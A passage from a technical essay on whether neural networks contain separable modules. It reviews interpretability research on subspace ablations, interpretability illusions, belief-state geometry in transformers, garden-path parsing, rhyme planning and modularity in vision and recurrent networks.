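h₁ = (a + b)/√2

h₂ = (a − b)/√2

and the later parts recover the signals with

a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

Suppose a is 6 and b is 2. Setting h₂ to zero makes both recovery formulas give (a + b)/2, so arithmetic and grammar each receive 4. Setting h₁ to zero instead gives arithmetic (a − b)/2 = 2 and grammar (b − a)/2 = −2. Removing either unit halves both signals and mixes each with the other. Because both abilities suffer, an experimenter may conclude that the layer has no modules.

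The signal a lies along the direction in which both units increase equally. To remove it, the experimenter subtracts a/√2 from each unit, which leaves h₁ = b/√2 and h₂ = −b/√2. Arithmetic now receives 0, while grammar still receives 2. Removing the direction for b has the opposite effect. The layer therefore shows a clean double dissociation, but only if the experimenter removes directions instead of units.

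Rotating the layer turns these two directions into separate coordinates. Saha and colleagues use rotation as the middle level of a hierarchy. The strictest level allows only a permutation, which reorders the units without mixing them, so each function must have its own units. The loosest allows any reversible linear map within certain bounds, including maps that stretch or slant the layer.

Some signals need this extra freedom. If h₁ = a + 0.6b and h₂ = 0.8b, the two signals lie along directions that are not perpendicular, and no rotation separates them cleanly. A linear map can recover them exactly:

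a = h₁ − 0.75h₂

b = 1.25h₂

After applying the map, Saha and colleagues divide the new coordinates into one block for function A, one for function B and a remainder for everything else. In recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps, they set one block to zero at every step, map the result back to the original units and let the network continue. They score the outcome with a double dissociation index:

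DDI = smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss

Negative results count as zero. Suppose that removing A's block lowers the score on task A by 50 percentage points and on task B by 10, while removing B's block lowers the score on task B by 40 points and on task A by 5. The index is then 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

Single units are more special in some parts of a network than in others. In an ordinary layer, the function f acts on each unit separately, so a rotation before that step would change the result. No such function acts on the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, so there is less reason to expect anything to line up with them.

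### Can a flexible map find modules in anything?

Researchers usually find the right rotation by training. A rotation of 256 units has 32,640 adjustable numbers, and a general linear map has 65,536. With so much freedom, the search might create the separation rather than find it in the network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen in an extreme case. The paper studies causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, moves part of the internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A learned map determines which part to move.

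The theorem shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can take any form, every network that solves a task fits every algorithm for that task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different internal states, which lets an unrestricted map identify the input from the state. The map can then, in effect, compute the algorithm's answer and select an internal state that leads to it. Because the map does this computation, the match reveals very little about the network.

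The experiments support this. In one task, the model read that Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, and it had to supply "Juana". Flexible nonlinear maps fitted an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model had finished training, and the quality of their fit roughly tracked the model's performance on the task.

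The theorem does not cover linear maps, so it does not refute Saha and colleagues, but it does make unrestricted maps useless as evidence of modules. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. They admit that they have no principled way to limit the maps in other cases. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself.

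### Misleading directions

Linear methods can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The first unit holds x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

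Suppose the network is processing 1, and an experimenter copies in the activity produced by 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to store the number, although h₁ normally has no effect on the output and h₂ is normally zero. The output changed because the intervention used the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to raise h₂.

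Ablation can mislead in the same way. With an input of 1, removing the combined direction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. An experimenter could conclude that the network depends on this direction, even though h₃ still equals the correct output, 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using a task like the one with the mango. Swapping the activity of a whole layer of ordinary units between two sentences did not move the model towards the wrong name, but swapping only the part along one learned direction in that layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%.

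The 3,072 units in that layer feed only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of their activity have no effect on the rest of the model. When Makelov and colleagues kept only the part of the learned direction that could affect later components, the effect dropped to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Values above 100% mean that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

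Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects good directions. In the copying network, h₃ carries the number. But the readable part of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and exchanging activity along this part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They regard such effects as facts about a network's geometry, not as illusions. They also note that the learned direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything.

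Their example shows that the check is not conclusive on its own. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy network is a special case, since rotating its hidden units would make the suspicious direction look like the genuine one. They also answer the point about the 4.2% in advance, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter even if it cannot reverse the answer by itself.

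The later paper *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a thought experiment. Suppose a language model chooses correctly between "is" and "are", and researchers add one unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. No other part of the model uses this unit, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a direction that combines it with the unit that controls the verb would make gender appear to determine whether the verb is singular or plural. An experimenter could take "The man next to the counter", copy in activity along that direction from a sentence about a woman, and get "are".

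The direction that controls the verb is active in normal use, unlike the copying network's second unit. The problem also occurs in real models, where *Parasite Features* reports false connections of this kind, found with linear maps, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

### Controls against false modules

Saha and colleagues have some protection because they do not choose their subspaces mainly by the effects of an intervention. In recurrent networks, they train the map so that a simple readout can perform each task from its own subspace, then test the effects of removal on new trials. A subspace that contains the right information but plays no part in the computation should fail that test. The protection is incomplete because, during training, they keep the version of the map that does best on a rough estimate of the dissociation.

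They also test whether equally flexible maps can create a dissociation where none exists. Ten networks learned to report either the motion or the colour of a display, depending on a cue. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261. When the experimenters shuffled the correct answers and retrained the maps, the average fell to 0.010. Random maps with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009.

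Another control uses tasks that ought to share machinery. In one pair, networks had to compare two stimuli, either at once or after a delay. With the most favourable settings, the index for this pair reached at most 0.052, while the best result for two unrelated tasks was 0.704. This is good evidence that the method does not simply separate any two tasks the experimenter chooses.

These controls might not catch a parasite feature. The unused gender unit holds real information, and shuffling the labels removes the pattern that a false connection would depend on. A linear map could therefore fail on shuffled labels and still combine two real but unrelated directions. Limits on stretching help, because a map that greatly magnifies one direction can make a faint trace look important. Yet in a vision model, some of the maps Saha and colleagues learned stretched one direction about 10,000 times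 as much as another.

Testing on new inputs is a different kind of check. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another set, which suggests that it had memorised the names. But a false connection between gender and verbs might hold for any sentence, so this test might not expose it. Success under intervention also leaves a function's location uncertain. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that two models can agree about the results of every intervention without showing where the network represents each variable.

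The most convincing support comes from knowing how the network normally uses a direction. Earlier research had identified the attention heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream would most strongly shift those heads from one name to the other. Exchanging activity along it had an effect of 111.5%, although nobody had trained that direction to change the model's answers. The calculation required detailed knowledge of those heads, so it can't replace a general search for modules.

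## Do networks form and confirm hypotheses?

Whether part of a trained network forms and confirms hypotheses depends on what counts as doing so. Fodor's description is broad enough to cover any nondemonstrative inference, even that of an email filter that adds up points for suspicious words and blocks any message that scores above ten.

This sense of "confirming hypotheses" is so broad that it covers every program that classifies things. That makes the comparison between minds and networks too easy, and we learn almost nothing about how a network works from the fact that it confirms hypotheses this way.

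A network's outputs do not supply the missing detail. Training usually penalises a network more heavily the less probability it gave to the right answer. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) sets out the standard proof that, with unlimited data and capacity, this penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities equal those that Bayes' rule gives. A well-trained network should therefore come close to the right degrees of support, however it computes them.

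In one test by Agarwal and colleagues, each sequence came from a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and a small transformer saw the pairs one at a time. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain, and each should get a probability of 1/8 for the next input. The transformer misplaced only about 2.7% of the probability on average. It could not have memorised the answers, since training used 100,000 pairings out of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ones. But a network can get the same result by spreading the probability evenly over the unused outputs, without representing any complete pairing. Agarwal and colleagues say that their claim concerns the function from input to output.

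A stricter test is whether the system contains several candidate hypotheses before one is selected, whether the strength of each varies with the evidence, and whether changing those strengths changes the output accordingly. The email filter has a score that varies with the evidence and controls the output, but it has no rival candidates.

These signs demand more than Fodor did, so a network without them could still resemble an input system as he described it.

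### Speech recognisers with explicit candidates

Many speech recognisers of the 1980s and 1990s had all three signs by design. They combined an acoustic model, which estimated how probable a sound was given certain words, with a language model, which estimated how probable those words were in the first place. The program then searched for the sequence of words with the highest score:

score = P(sound | words) × P(words)

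Suppose the sound fits "wreck a nice beach" better than "recognise speech" by 3 to 2, but the language model gives "recognise speech" 50 times the probability. The combined odds are then 100 to 3 in favour of "recognise speech".

The program had far too many sequences to score, so it kept a limited list of the best partial ones and dropped others as more sound arrived. An engineer could print the list, watch the scores change, and delete the leading candidate to let the runner-up win. Nobody writes such a list into a transformer. If a transformer has one, it developed during training, and researchers have to find it among the activations.

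### Belief states in the residual stream

The acoustic models in those recognisers were usually hidden Markov models, and researchers now use the same kind of model to test transformers. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols cannot be sure of the current state but can calculate a probability for each possible state. Researchers call this set of probabilities the belief state, but they don't mean belief in the ordinary sense.

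Suppose a process has three states and emits three symbols, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with a probability of 0.9 or moves to either of the others with a probability of 0.05 each, then emits a symbol. State 1 emits A 85% of the time and B or C 7.5% of the time each. States 2 and 3 favour B and C respectively, with the same probabilities. At the start, each state has a probability of a third. If the first symbol is A, the probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. A second A would raise the probability of state 1 to 0.97. A B would instead change the three probabilities to 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, so states 1 and 2 would both remain plausible.

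In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process of this kind. They trained it only to predict the next symbol and never gave it the hidden states. They ran every possible sequence through the network and used linear regression to look for a map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three probabilities.

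Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The correct points for Mess3 form a fractal, and the map recovered this pattern from the network. When Shai and colleagues fitted a map to 20% of the data, it also recovered the fractal from the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

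In Mess3, the belief state can be calculated from the probabilities of the next symbol, so the map might have recovered only the network's prediction of that symbol. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer waiting for the first random bit and one waiting for the second both give 1 a probability of one half, but they have different expectations for the bits after that.

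Distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network thus distinguished between hypotheses even when they gave the same forecast for the next symbol. This pattern appeared only when the regression used all the layers together, since no single layer contained all of it.

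These results show that several candidates grow stronger or weaker with the evidence, but not that the network uses them. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the network carries out Bayesian updating. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that attention heads do part of this updating. An observer can apply Bayes' rule to one symbol after another, whereas attention gathers information from earlier positions in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues adjusted the equations for optimal prediction to account for this, and the adjusted equations predicted the attention patterns in detail.

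### A posterior the network does not use

Shai's regression is a probe, a simple map from a network's activations to some quantity of interest. A probe might find the correct posterior (the probabilities given the evidence) in a network that never uses it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found such a case in Shai's Mess3 network. Ordinary regression recovered the belief states almost perfectly. But when they edited the activations along the directions it had found to encode a different belief state, the network's predictions hardly changed.

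The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. If the directions of activity vary independently, each one gets the weight

weight = covariance with the target / variance

Suppose one direction has a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, so its weight is 0.5. A second direction has a covariance of only 0.0001 but a variance of 0.00001, so its weight is 10. The probe therefore points almost entirely along the second direction, and an edit along the probe barely changes the first. In Shai's network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

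Ridge regression penalises large weights, which in effect adds a constant to each variance. With a constant of 0.01, the weights in the example become roughly 0.5 and 0.01. Emneby and colleagues tried penalties of different strengths and kept the one whose probe best controlled the network. This probe decoded the belief states less accurately, but edits along it changed the predictions mostly as the new belief states required. The average squared error after an edit fell from 0.214 to 0.002.

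They compared both probes with a search only for directions whose activity affected the output. The ridge probe's directions were 29° from the ones this search found, while the ordinary probe's were almost at right angles to them. The regression itself never used the results of interventions, so this agreement is good evidence that the network uses directions close to those the ridge probe found.

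The edit is weaker evidence that the network uses hypotheses. Emneby and colleagues examined the last stage before the output, and in Mess3 the belief state and the forecast carry the same information. The edit may therefore have changed the forecast itself rather than hypotheses that the network would later use to make a forecast.

### Replacing one belief state with another

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two simple random machines that respond to each other. Using linear probes, they found a separate belief state for each machine, in its own subspace. They then replaced the belief state for one machine with the one that a different sequence would have produced.

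This closed about 98% of the gap between an edit with no effect and the accuracy of the unedited network. When Ehrlich and colleagues mixed the old and new belief states in different proportions, the predictions were also intermediate. These networks therefore show rival candidates, graded support and causal use together. But the method did not work well for every process they tried.

Similar results in ordinary language models are more surprising, because nobody trained these models on the processes being tested. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models 20,000-letter strings generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

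Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief states at the last ten letters with those from another sequence. Doing this in the final third of the layers moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief states implied. Inserting a random belief state did not move them towards the same target. Edits in early layers often had little lasting effect, because later layers seemed to restore the original prediction, perhaps from the letters still available through attention.

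The difficulty with Mess3 also arises here, in a milder form. In some of the processes, the probes recovered more about the hidden states than the next-letter forecast could explain. But editing a belief state also changed the forecast it contains, and Balcells and colleagues accept that this change could explain the effect on the output. Other edits, which left the forecast unchanged, altered what later layers represented, but whether they affect predictions of later letters is unresolved. The models therefore show candidate hypotheses with graded support, but the causal role of those candidates is only partly established.

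Strings of three letters are also very different from ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the hidden process in the toy experiments determines the whole language, so the results may not apply to natural language.

In ordinary text, even a triangle in the activations may not represent a mixture of hypotheses. It could form because one feature responds to the start of a document, another to the middle and a third to the end. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns of this kind of artefact and calls its own candidates from large language models preliminary.

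### Two readings of one sentence

Readers form hypotheses about grammar when they read natural text. After the words "After the politician signed the bill", a reader may assume that the politician signed the bill and expect a comma. But the next word could be "was", in which case the bill is the subject of a new clause and the politician signed something else. Psychologists call sentences like this garden-path sentences, because they lead readers towards a structure that turns out to be wrong.

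Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied such sentences mainly in Pythia-70m, a very small language model. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Among the features that influenced how the model continued a sentence, some responded to the objects of verbs and others to subjects or the ends of clauses.

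At the ambiguous point, features for both readings were active. A separate probe for grammatical relations also gave each reading some probability. Hanna and Mueller then turned the subject features up, switched the object features off and adjusted the features for the ends of clauses. The model's preference changed from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no such effect.

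This is good evidence of rival candidates that affect the output. The evidence for graded support is weaker. Replacing "signed" with "arrived", which takes no object, weakens the model's preference for the comma, but this measures the output and not the strength of each reading inside the model. The intervention also changed the features for both readings at once, so it does not show that strengthening one reading weakens the other. Hanna and Mueller leave open whether the model has any mechanism for deciding between the readings.

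The features they found also explain the model only partly. On a scale where 1 means that the features reproduce the full model's preference, they scored 3.48 for sentences like the one about the politician and 0.20 for another type. Some influential features had nothing to do with grammar, including one that simply responded to the word "the".

An input system should also pass its winning hypothesis on to the rest of the mind. Hanna and Mueller tested something similar in a larger model, Gemma-2-2b, by asking it questions about completed sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because somebody fed the chicken to the boy. The model answered most of these questions correctly, but the features it used had almost no overlap with those it had used to process the sentence. Many of them just favoured "yes" or "no".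 The model apparently made little use of any earlier grammatical analysis when answering.

### Rhyme words before the line

A model may also represent candidates for words it has yet to write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the feature for one rhyme word and adding another changed how the second line ended. The same edit at other positions had no effect.

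The experiment shows that there are several candidates and that they are used causally, but it is less clear what would count as evidence for one of them. "Rabbit" is a possible ending for a line that does not exist yet, not a hypothesis about what caused the first line, and many other endings would be equally correct. One could call it a hypothesis about how the text continues, since training rewards such predictions, but in Fodor's scheme central systems decide what to say, not perception.

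Results from other models are mixed. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could use a probe at the end of the first line to decode the coming rhyme in three families of models, more clearly in the larger ones. But when they copied activations from one prompt into another, only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. In the other models, the probe had found a rhyme that the model did not seem to be using at that point.

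*What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, describes planning as universal in models with at least a billion parameters, because steering changed the rhyme in many of them. The difference in method may explain part of the conflict. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, and a large enough addition could change the rhyme even in a model that does not normally rely on that direction.

Planning over short distances is easier to demonstrate. A writer about to use the word "accountant" needs to put "an" before it rather than "a". *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that some models have features for the coming word that lead them to write "an", and that removing these features changes the output. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

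### Inference without a module

A network could have all three signs without containing anything like an input system. The man with the slow kitchen clock also compares hypotheses, changes his mind as evidence arrives and acts on the result, but he does this with his central systems. Their inferences are also nondemonstrative, but they can draw on far more information than input systems can.

The experiments on belief states were not designed to measure that difference. Shai's transformer learned about only one random process, so it held no other relevant information for a module to ignore. The language models in the study by Balcells and colleagues hold much other information, but the prompts contained only letters from the process. A test of encapsulation would have to add relevant outside information, such as a true statement about which hidden state the process is in, and check whether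 the belief state changes.

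## Do vision and recurrent networks divide into separable functions?

Researchers must find a separable part of a network before they can test whether it is encapsulated. They have looked mainly in vision networks, which classify images, and in small recurrent networks trained on tasks from psychology laboratories. They have searched among the weights, the units and, most recently, the subspaces. Nearly all the work on weights and units dates from 2019 to 2024. It is now of historical interest because the networks were tiny or have long been superseded, but later researchers have kept many of its tasks and tests.

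### Clusters of connected units

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues asked whether ordinary training produces structural modules. They divided each network's units into 12 groups, using a standard algorithm that seeks the lowest normalised cut. If the connections were unrelated to the groups, about 11/12 of each group's connection strength would lead outside it, giving a cut of about 11 when summed over the 12 groups. Untrained networks with four hidden layers scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

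Training usually lowered the cut, but this could happen merely because training makes some weights much larger than others. The algorithm can then build groups around the few strong connections even if their positions are random. To control for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so only a cut lower than those of the shuffled networks suggests that training arranged the weights into groups.

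The results depended on the type of network and how it was trained. Simple layered networks usually had a lower cut than their shuffled versions if they were trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, or pruning, which removes weak connections. In small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image, pruning gave no advantage over the shuffled versions. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, each had a lower cut than 99 of its 100 shuffled versions.

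Even so, the groups were far from separate. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A very low cut could also be misleading. With one training method, a few units sometimes lost nearly all their connections to the rest of the network, which brought the cut close to zero. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks because the cut was then a poor guide to how the other units were organised.

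They suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they put two handwritten digits side by side in one image. Some networks had to give the last digit of the sum, so they could process each half of the image separately and then combine the results. Others saw the same digit twice and only had to name it. The networks that added were more clustered relative to their shuffled versions, as expected, but their absolute cut was no lower.

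These measurements do not show what the clusters do. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed one cluster's units from one layer at a time, then compared the damage with the effect of removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Clusters ranked among the most damaging groups more often than chance would predict, but in ResNet18, one of the ImageNet classifiers, they were on average slightly less important than random groups.

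Hod and colleagues also tested whether a cluster mattered more for some classes of image than for others. Removing a cluster used only to recognise cats, for example, should reduce accuracy on cats but not on lorries. They found significant specialisation of this kind in almost no condition, and removing a cluster often reduced accuracy more evenly across classes than removing random units did.

In a different test, Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite all of a cluster's units as strongly as possible, and did the same for random groups of units. The clusters usually responded more strongly to their images than the random groups did to theirs, which suggests that the units in a cluster detect related features. So a cluster may well have a function, even if that function doesn't correspond to a class. Units that detect curves, for example, could help the network recognise both cats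 and lorries.

None of this is a double dissociation, because a large drop in overall accuracy could mean that a cluster supports everything the network does. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that modules in graph theory differ in important ways from modules in engineering. Hod and colleagues recommend clustering as a way to find groups worth studying, since their method does not identify what any group computes.

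### Masks for addition and for single classes

Csordás and colleagues instead started from the function, using their masks to find the weights that each subtask needs. To learn a mask, the program gave each weight a probability of being kept. At each step, it sampled several masks from these probabilities, then adjusted the probabilities according to how well the masked network performed. At the end, it kept every weight whose probability was above one half.

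They first tested whether a network uses different parts for different functions. Their networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the sum or product, with an extra input specifying the operation. Both operations used the same input and output units, which should encourage the network to share weights between them. The two masks nevertheless overlapped much less in the middle of the network than in its first and last layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

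When an ordinary layered network had only the weights for addition, it tended to add even when the input told it to multiply, as one would expect if the mask had isolated an adder. An LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to store and what to forget, tended to give invalid answers instead. Csordás and colleagues took this as a sign that the LSTM's two operations were more intertwined.

To test whether networks also reuse their parts, the researchers trained some to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The layered network received only one pair at a time, so that it could use the same weights for both sums.

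The networks learned a separate adder for each of the two sums. With only the weights for the first sum, the layered network got every first sum right but only about 1% of the second sums, no better than guessing among 100 possible answers. With those weights removed and all the others restored, it got 20% of the first sums and 94% of the second sums right, and the LSTM got 2% and 100%. Repeating the tests with the weights for the second sum gave nearly the same results with the sums swapped.

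This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same function. It shows that the network computes the two sums with separate machinery, but the machinery differs only in where its inputs come from and where its outputs go. A double dissociation between two different tasks could arise for the same reason, so researchers need to know how the tasks' inputs and outputs are arranged before they attribute the separation to a difference in function.

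Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse an adder because delivering information to it is hard. The network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, then send each answer to the right output. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it, so learning a second adder may be easier than learning to reuse the first.

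Csordás and colleagues found a related weakness in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The full network could handle all the commands. They then learned a mask using examples that included "jump" alone and many combinations of other actions, but no combinations with "jump". If the network had one rule for "twice", the mask should have kept it, because "walk twice" needs it too. But the masked network did poorly on the missing combinations. The full network seems to have used particular weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule.

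The most surprising result came from image classifiers, because most people would expect them to share many features across classes. Csordás and colleagues learned a mask for nine of ten classes, keeping the output layer intact so that the network could still predict the tenth. Accuracy fell sharply on the omitted class and only slightly on the rest. When they left out aeroplanes, the network often misclassified them as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

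Since they repeated this for every class, the results for any two classes form a double dissociation. This is compatible with Hod and colleagues finding no class-specific clusters, because two classes can depend on different weights that lead into the same units. But the masks may exaggerate the separation. If the network used a weight for both aeroplanes and birds but could still recognise birds without it, the mask would tend to remove that weight, which would then appear to serve only aeroplanes.

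### Faces, objects and expressions

A region of the human brain responds strongly to faces, and neuroscientists have long argued about why. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022) used networks to test whether separating face recognition from other tasks has a computational advantage. According to *A tale of two lexica*, they trained two networks with the same architecture, one to recognise faces and the other to categorise objects. Each did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it.

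They also trained networks on both tasks at once. A summary from MIT reports that these networks "spontaneously segregate themselves" into separate systems for faces and objects. However, MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* explains that the early steps relied on general visual processing and only the final stages were specific to faces, as in the brain. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network."

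This separates two of Fodor's marks, domain specificity and innateness. He expected domain-specific systems to be largely innate, whereas these networks acquired a specialised system for faces through training. The training strongly encouraged this by presenting face recognition and object recognition as two tasks. But training on two tasks did not always produce the same degree of separation. According to an abstract of a talk on the research, listed by World Wide, networks that learned to recognise food or cars alongside objects separated the tasks less. Similarly, the human brain does not seem to have special regions for food or cars.

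*Challenging the Classical View* reports that networks trained only to recognise facial expressions also came to represent identity, and vice versa, whereas the classical view holds that people recognise the two through separate processes. A network can thus separate faces from objects while using much of the same information for two face tasks.

### Many tasks in one recurrent network

Recurrent networks make it easier to study how tasks share parts of a network, because researchers can train one small network on many simple tasks and know exactly what each task requires. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained networks on 20 related tasks, such as remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two signals. They measured how much each unit's activity varied during each task. In some networks the units formed clusters that were active in different sets of tasks, and removing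 a cluster impaired only some of the tasks.

The clusters depended on the function that turns a unit's input into its activation. They appeared with softplus, which gives only positive values, but were much less clear with tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues concluded that researchers might do better to study the activity of a tanh network as a whole.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for fixed points in networks trained on up to 15 tasks. Fixed points are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. In one task, the network received a direction, had to store it during a delay after the signal disappeared, and then had to output the same direction. It stored the direction as a position on a ring of fixed points. Activity near the ring moved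 towards it but did not drift around it, so the position lasted through the delay.

During the delay, the ring lay along directions of activity that did not affect the output, so the network could remember the direction without acting on it. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated so that the position on it affected the output. To check that this was the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input from the remembering signal to the responding signal in steps of 5%, and found a ring at every step.

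Another task was identical except that the network had to point in the opposite direction. A network trained on both tasks used the same ring for both. The tasks differed earlier, when the stimulus appeared. An unstable fixed point, which activity moves away from, was in a slightly different position in each task, so the same stimulus sent the activity to different places. After that, the network only had to store the direction of the response.

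Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable patterns dynamical motifs. They found shared motifs in every design they tested, including networks that were almost ten times as large and had no noise, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. When activations could only be positive, clusters of units carried out the motifs, and removing a cluster caused specific losses in performance.

These results differ from those of Csordás and colleagues, whose networks learned the same addition twice. This may be because the two additions used different input units, whereas the two memory tasks received the same stimulus through the same units, so reusing the ring required no extra routing. The results also suggest that it may be a mistake to look for a separate part for each task. Damage to the ring would presumably impair both memory tasks, which could hide the fact that the network has a distinct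 part for remembering directions.

Brains may combine shared subspaces with specialised cells. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that activity in two areas of cortex occupied the same subspaces at different stages of a task. The neurons' responses were also more clustered than random mixing would predict.

### Double dissociations between subspaces

In 2026 Saha and colleagues returned to the tanh networks, in which Yang's clusters had been unclear. They trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the tasks and focused on two that need different computations. In Anti, the network sees one stimulus and must respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, it sees two stimuli and must report the direction of the stronger one. The networks exceeded 95% accuracy on every task.

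For each unit, they first compared how much its activity varied during the two tasks:

specialisation = (variance in Anti − variance in DM1) / (variance in Anti + variance in DM1)

A unit with a variance of 0.9 in Anti and 0.1 in DM1 scores 0.8, and a unit that varies equally in both scores 0. Saha and colleagues counted a unit as specialised if its score was above 0.5 or below −0.5. By this standard, 74% of the units in the softplus network were specialised, but only 30% of those in the tanh network were.

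They then tried to separate the tasks by removing units, by rotating the activity and removing part of it, and by using a more general linear map. They scored each attempt with the double dissociation index, which subtracts the larger unintended loss of accuracy from the smaller intended one:

| How they divided the activity | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Single units, chosen by their variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
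| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better choice of units in the tanh network reached only 0.08. The units therefore could not be usefully divided between the two tasks, yet removing the right subspace impaired either task while largely sparing the other. This is direct evidence that a network with mixed units can still have separate functions.

In the softplus network, the linear maps scored 0.70 and the rotation scored 0.73. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation, and the search evidently missed a better map. A low score may therefore mean either that the tasks share machinery or that the search failed, and small differences between the methods mean little.

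The size of the index also depends on how far accuracy can fall. A response on these tasks counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that responded at random would be right a fifth of the time. A drop from 95% to 20% on one task would give an index of 0.75 if accuracy on the other did not fall. Accuracy can drop below chance, so 0.75 is not a strict maximum, but it suggests that 0.73 is close to a complete separation and that 0.47 is a substantial but partial one.

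The networks that judged either motion or colour had less accuracy to lose, because they started at 87% and guessing between two answers gives 50%. Their index of about 0.26 therefore reflects a stronger separation than it first appears to. Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 51% on motion but only to 84% on colour. Removing the colour subspace reduced accuracy to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. Only a general linear map separated the two functions; single units and rotations did not. This suggests that the directions for motion and colour are not perpendicular.

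Removing everything outside the two subspaces lowered accuracy on both judgements to about 72%, so the removed part contained something that both judgements used, or some duplicate information. The network therefore had two fairly separate parts and a third that served both functions.

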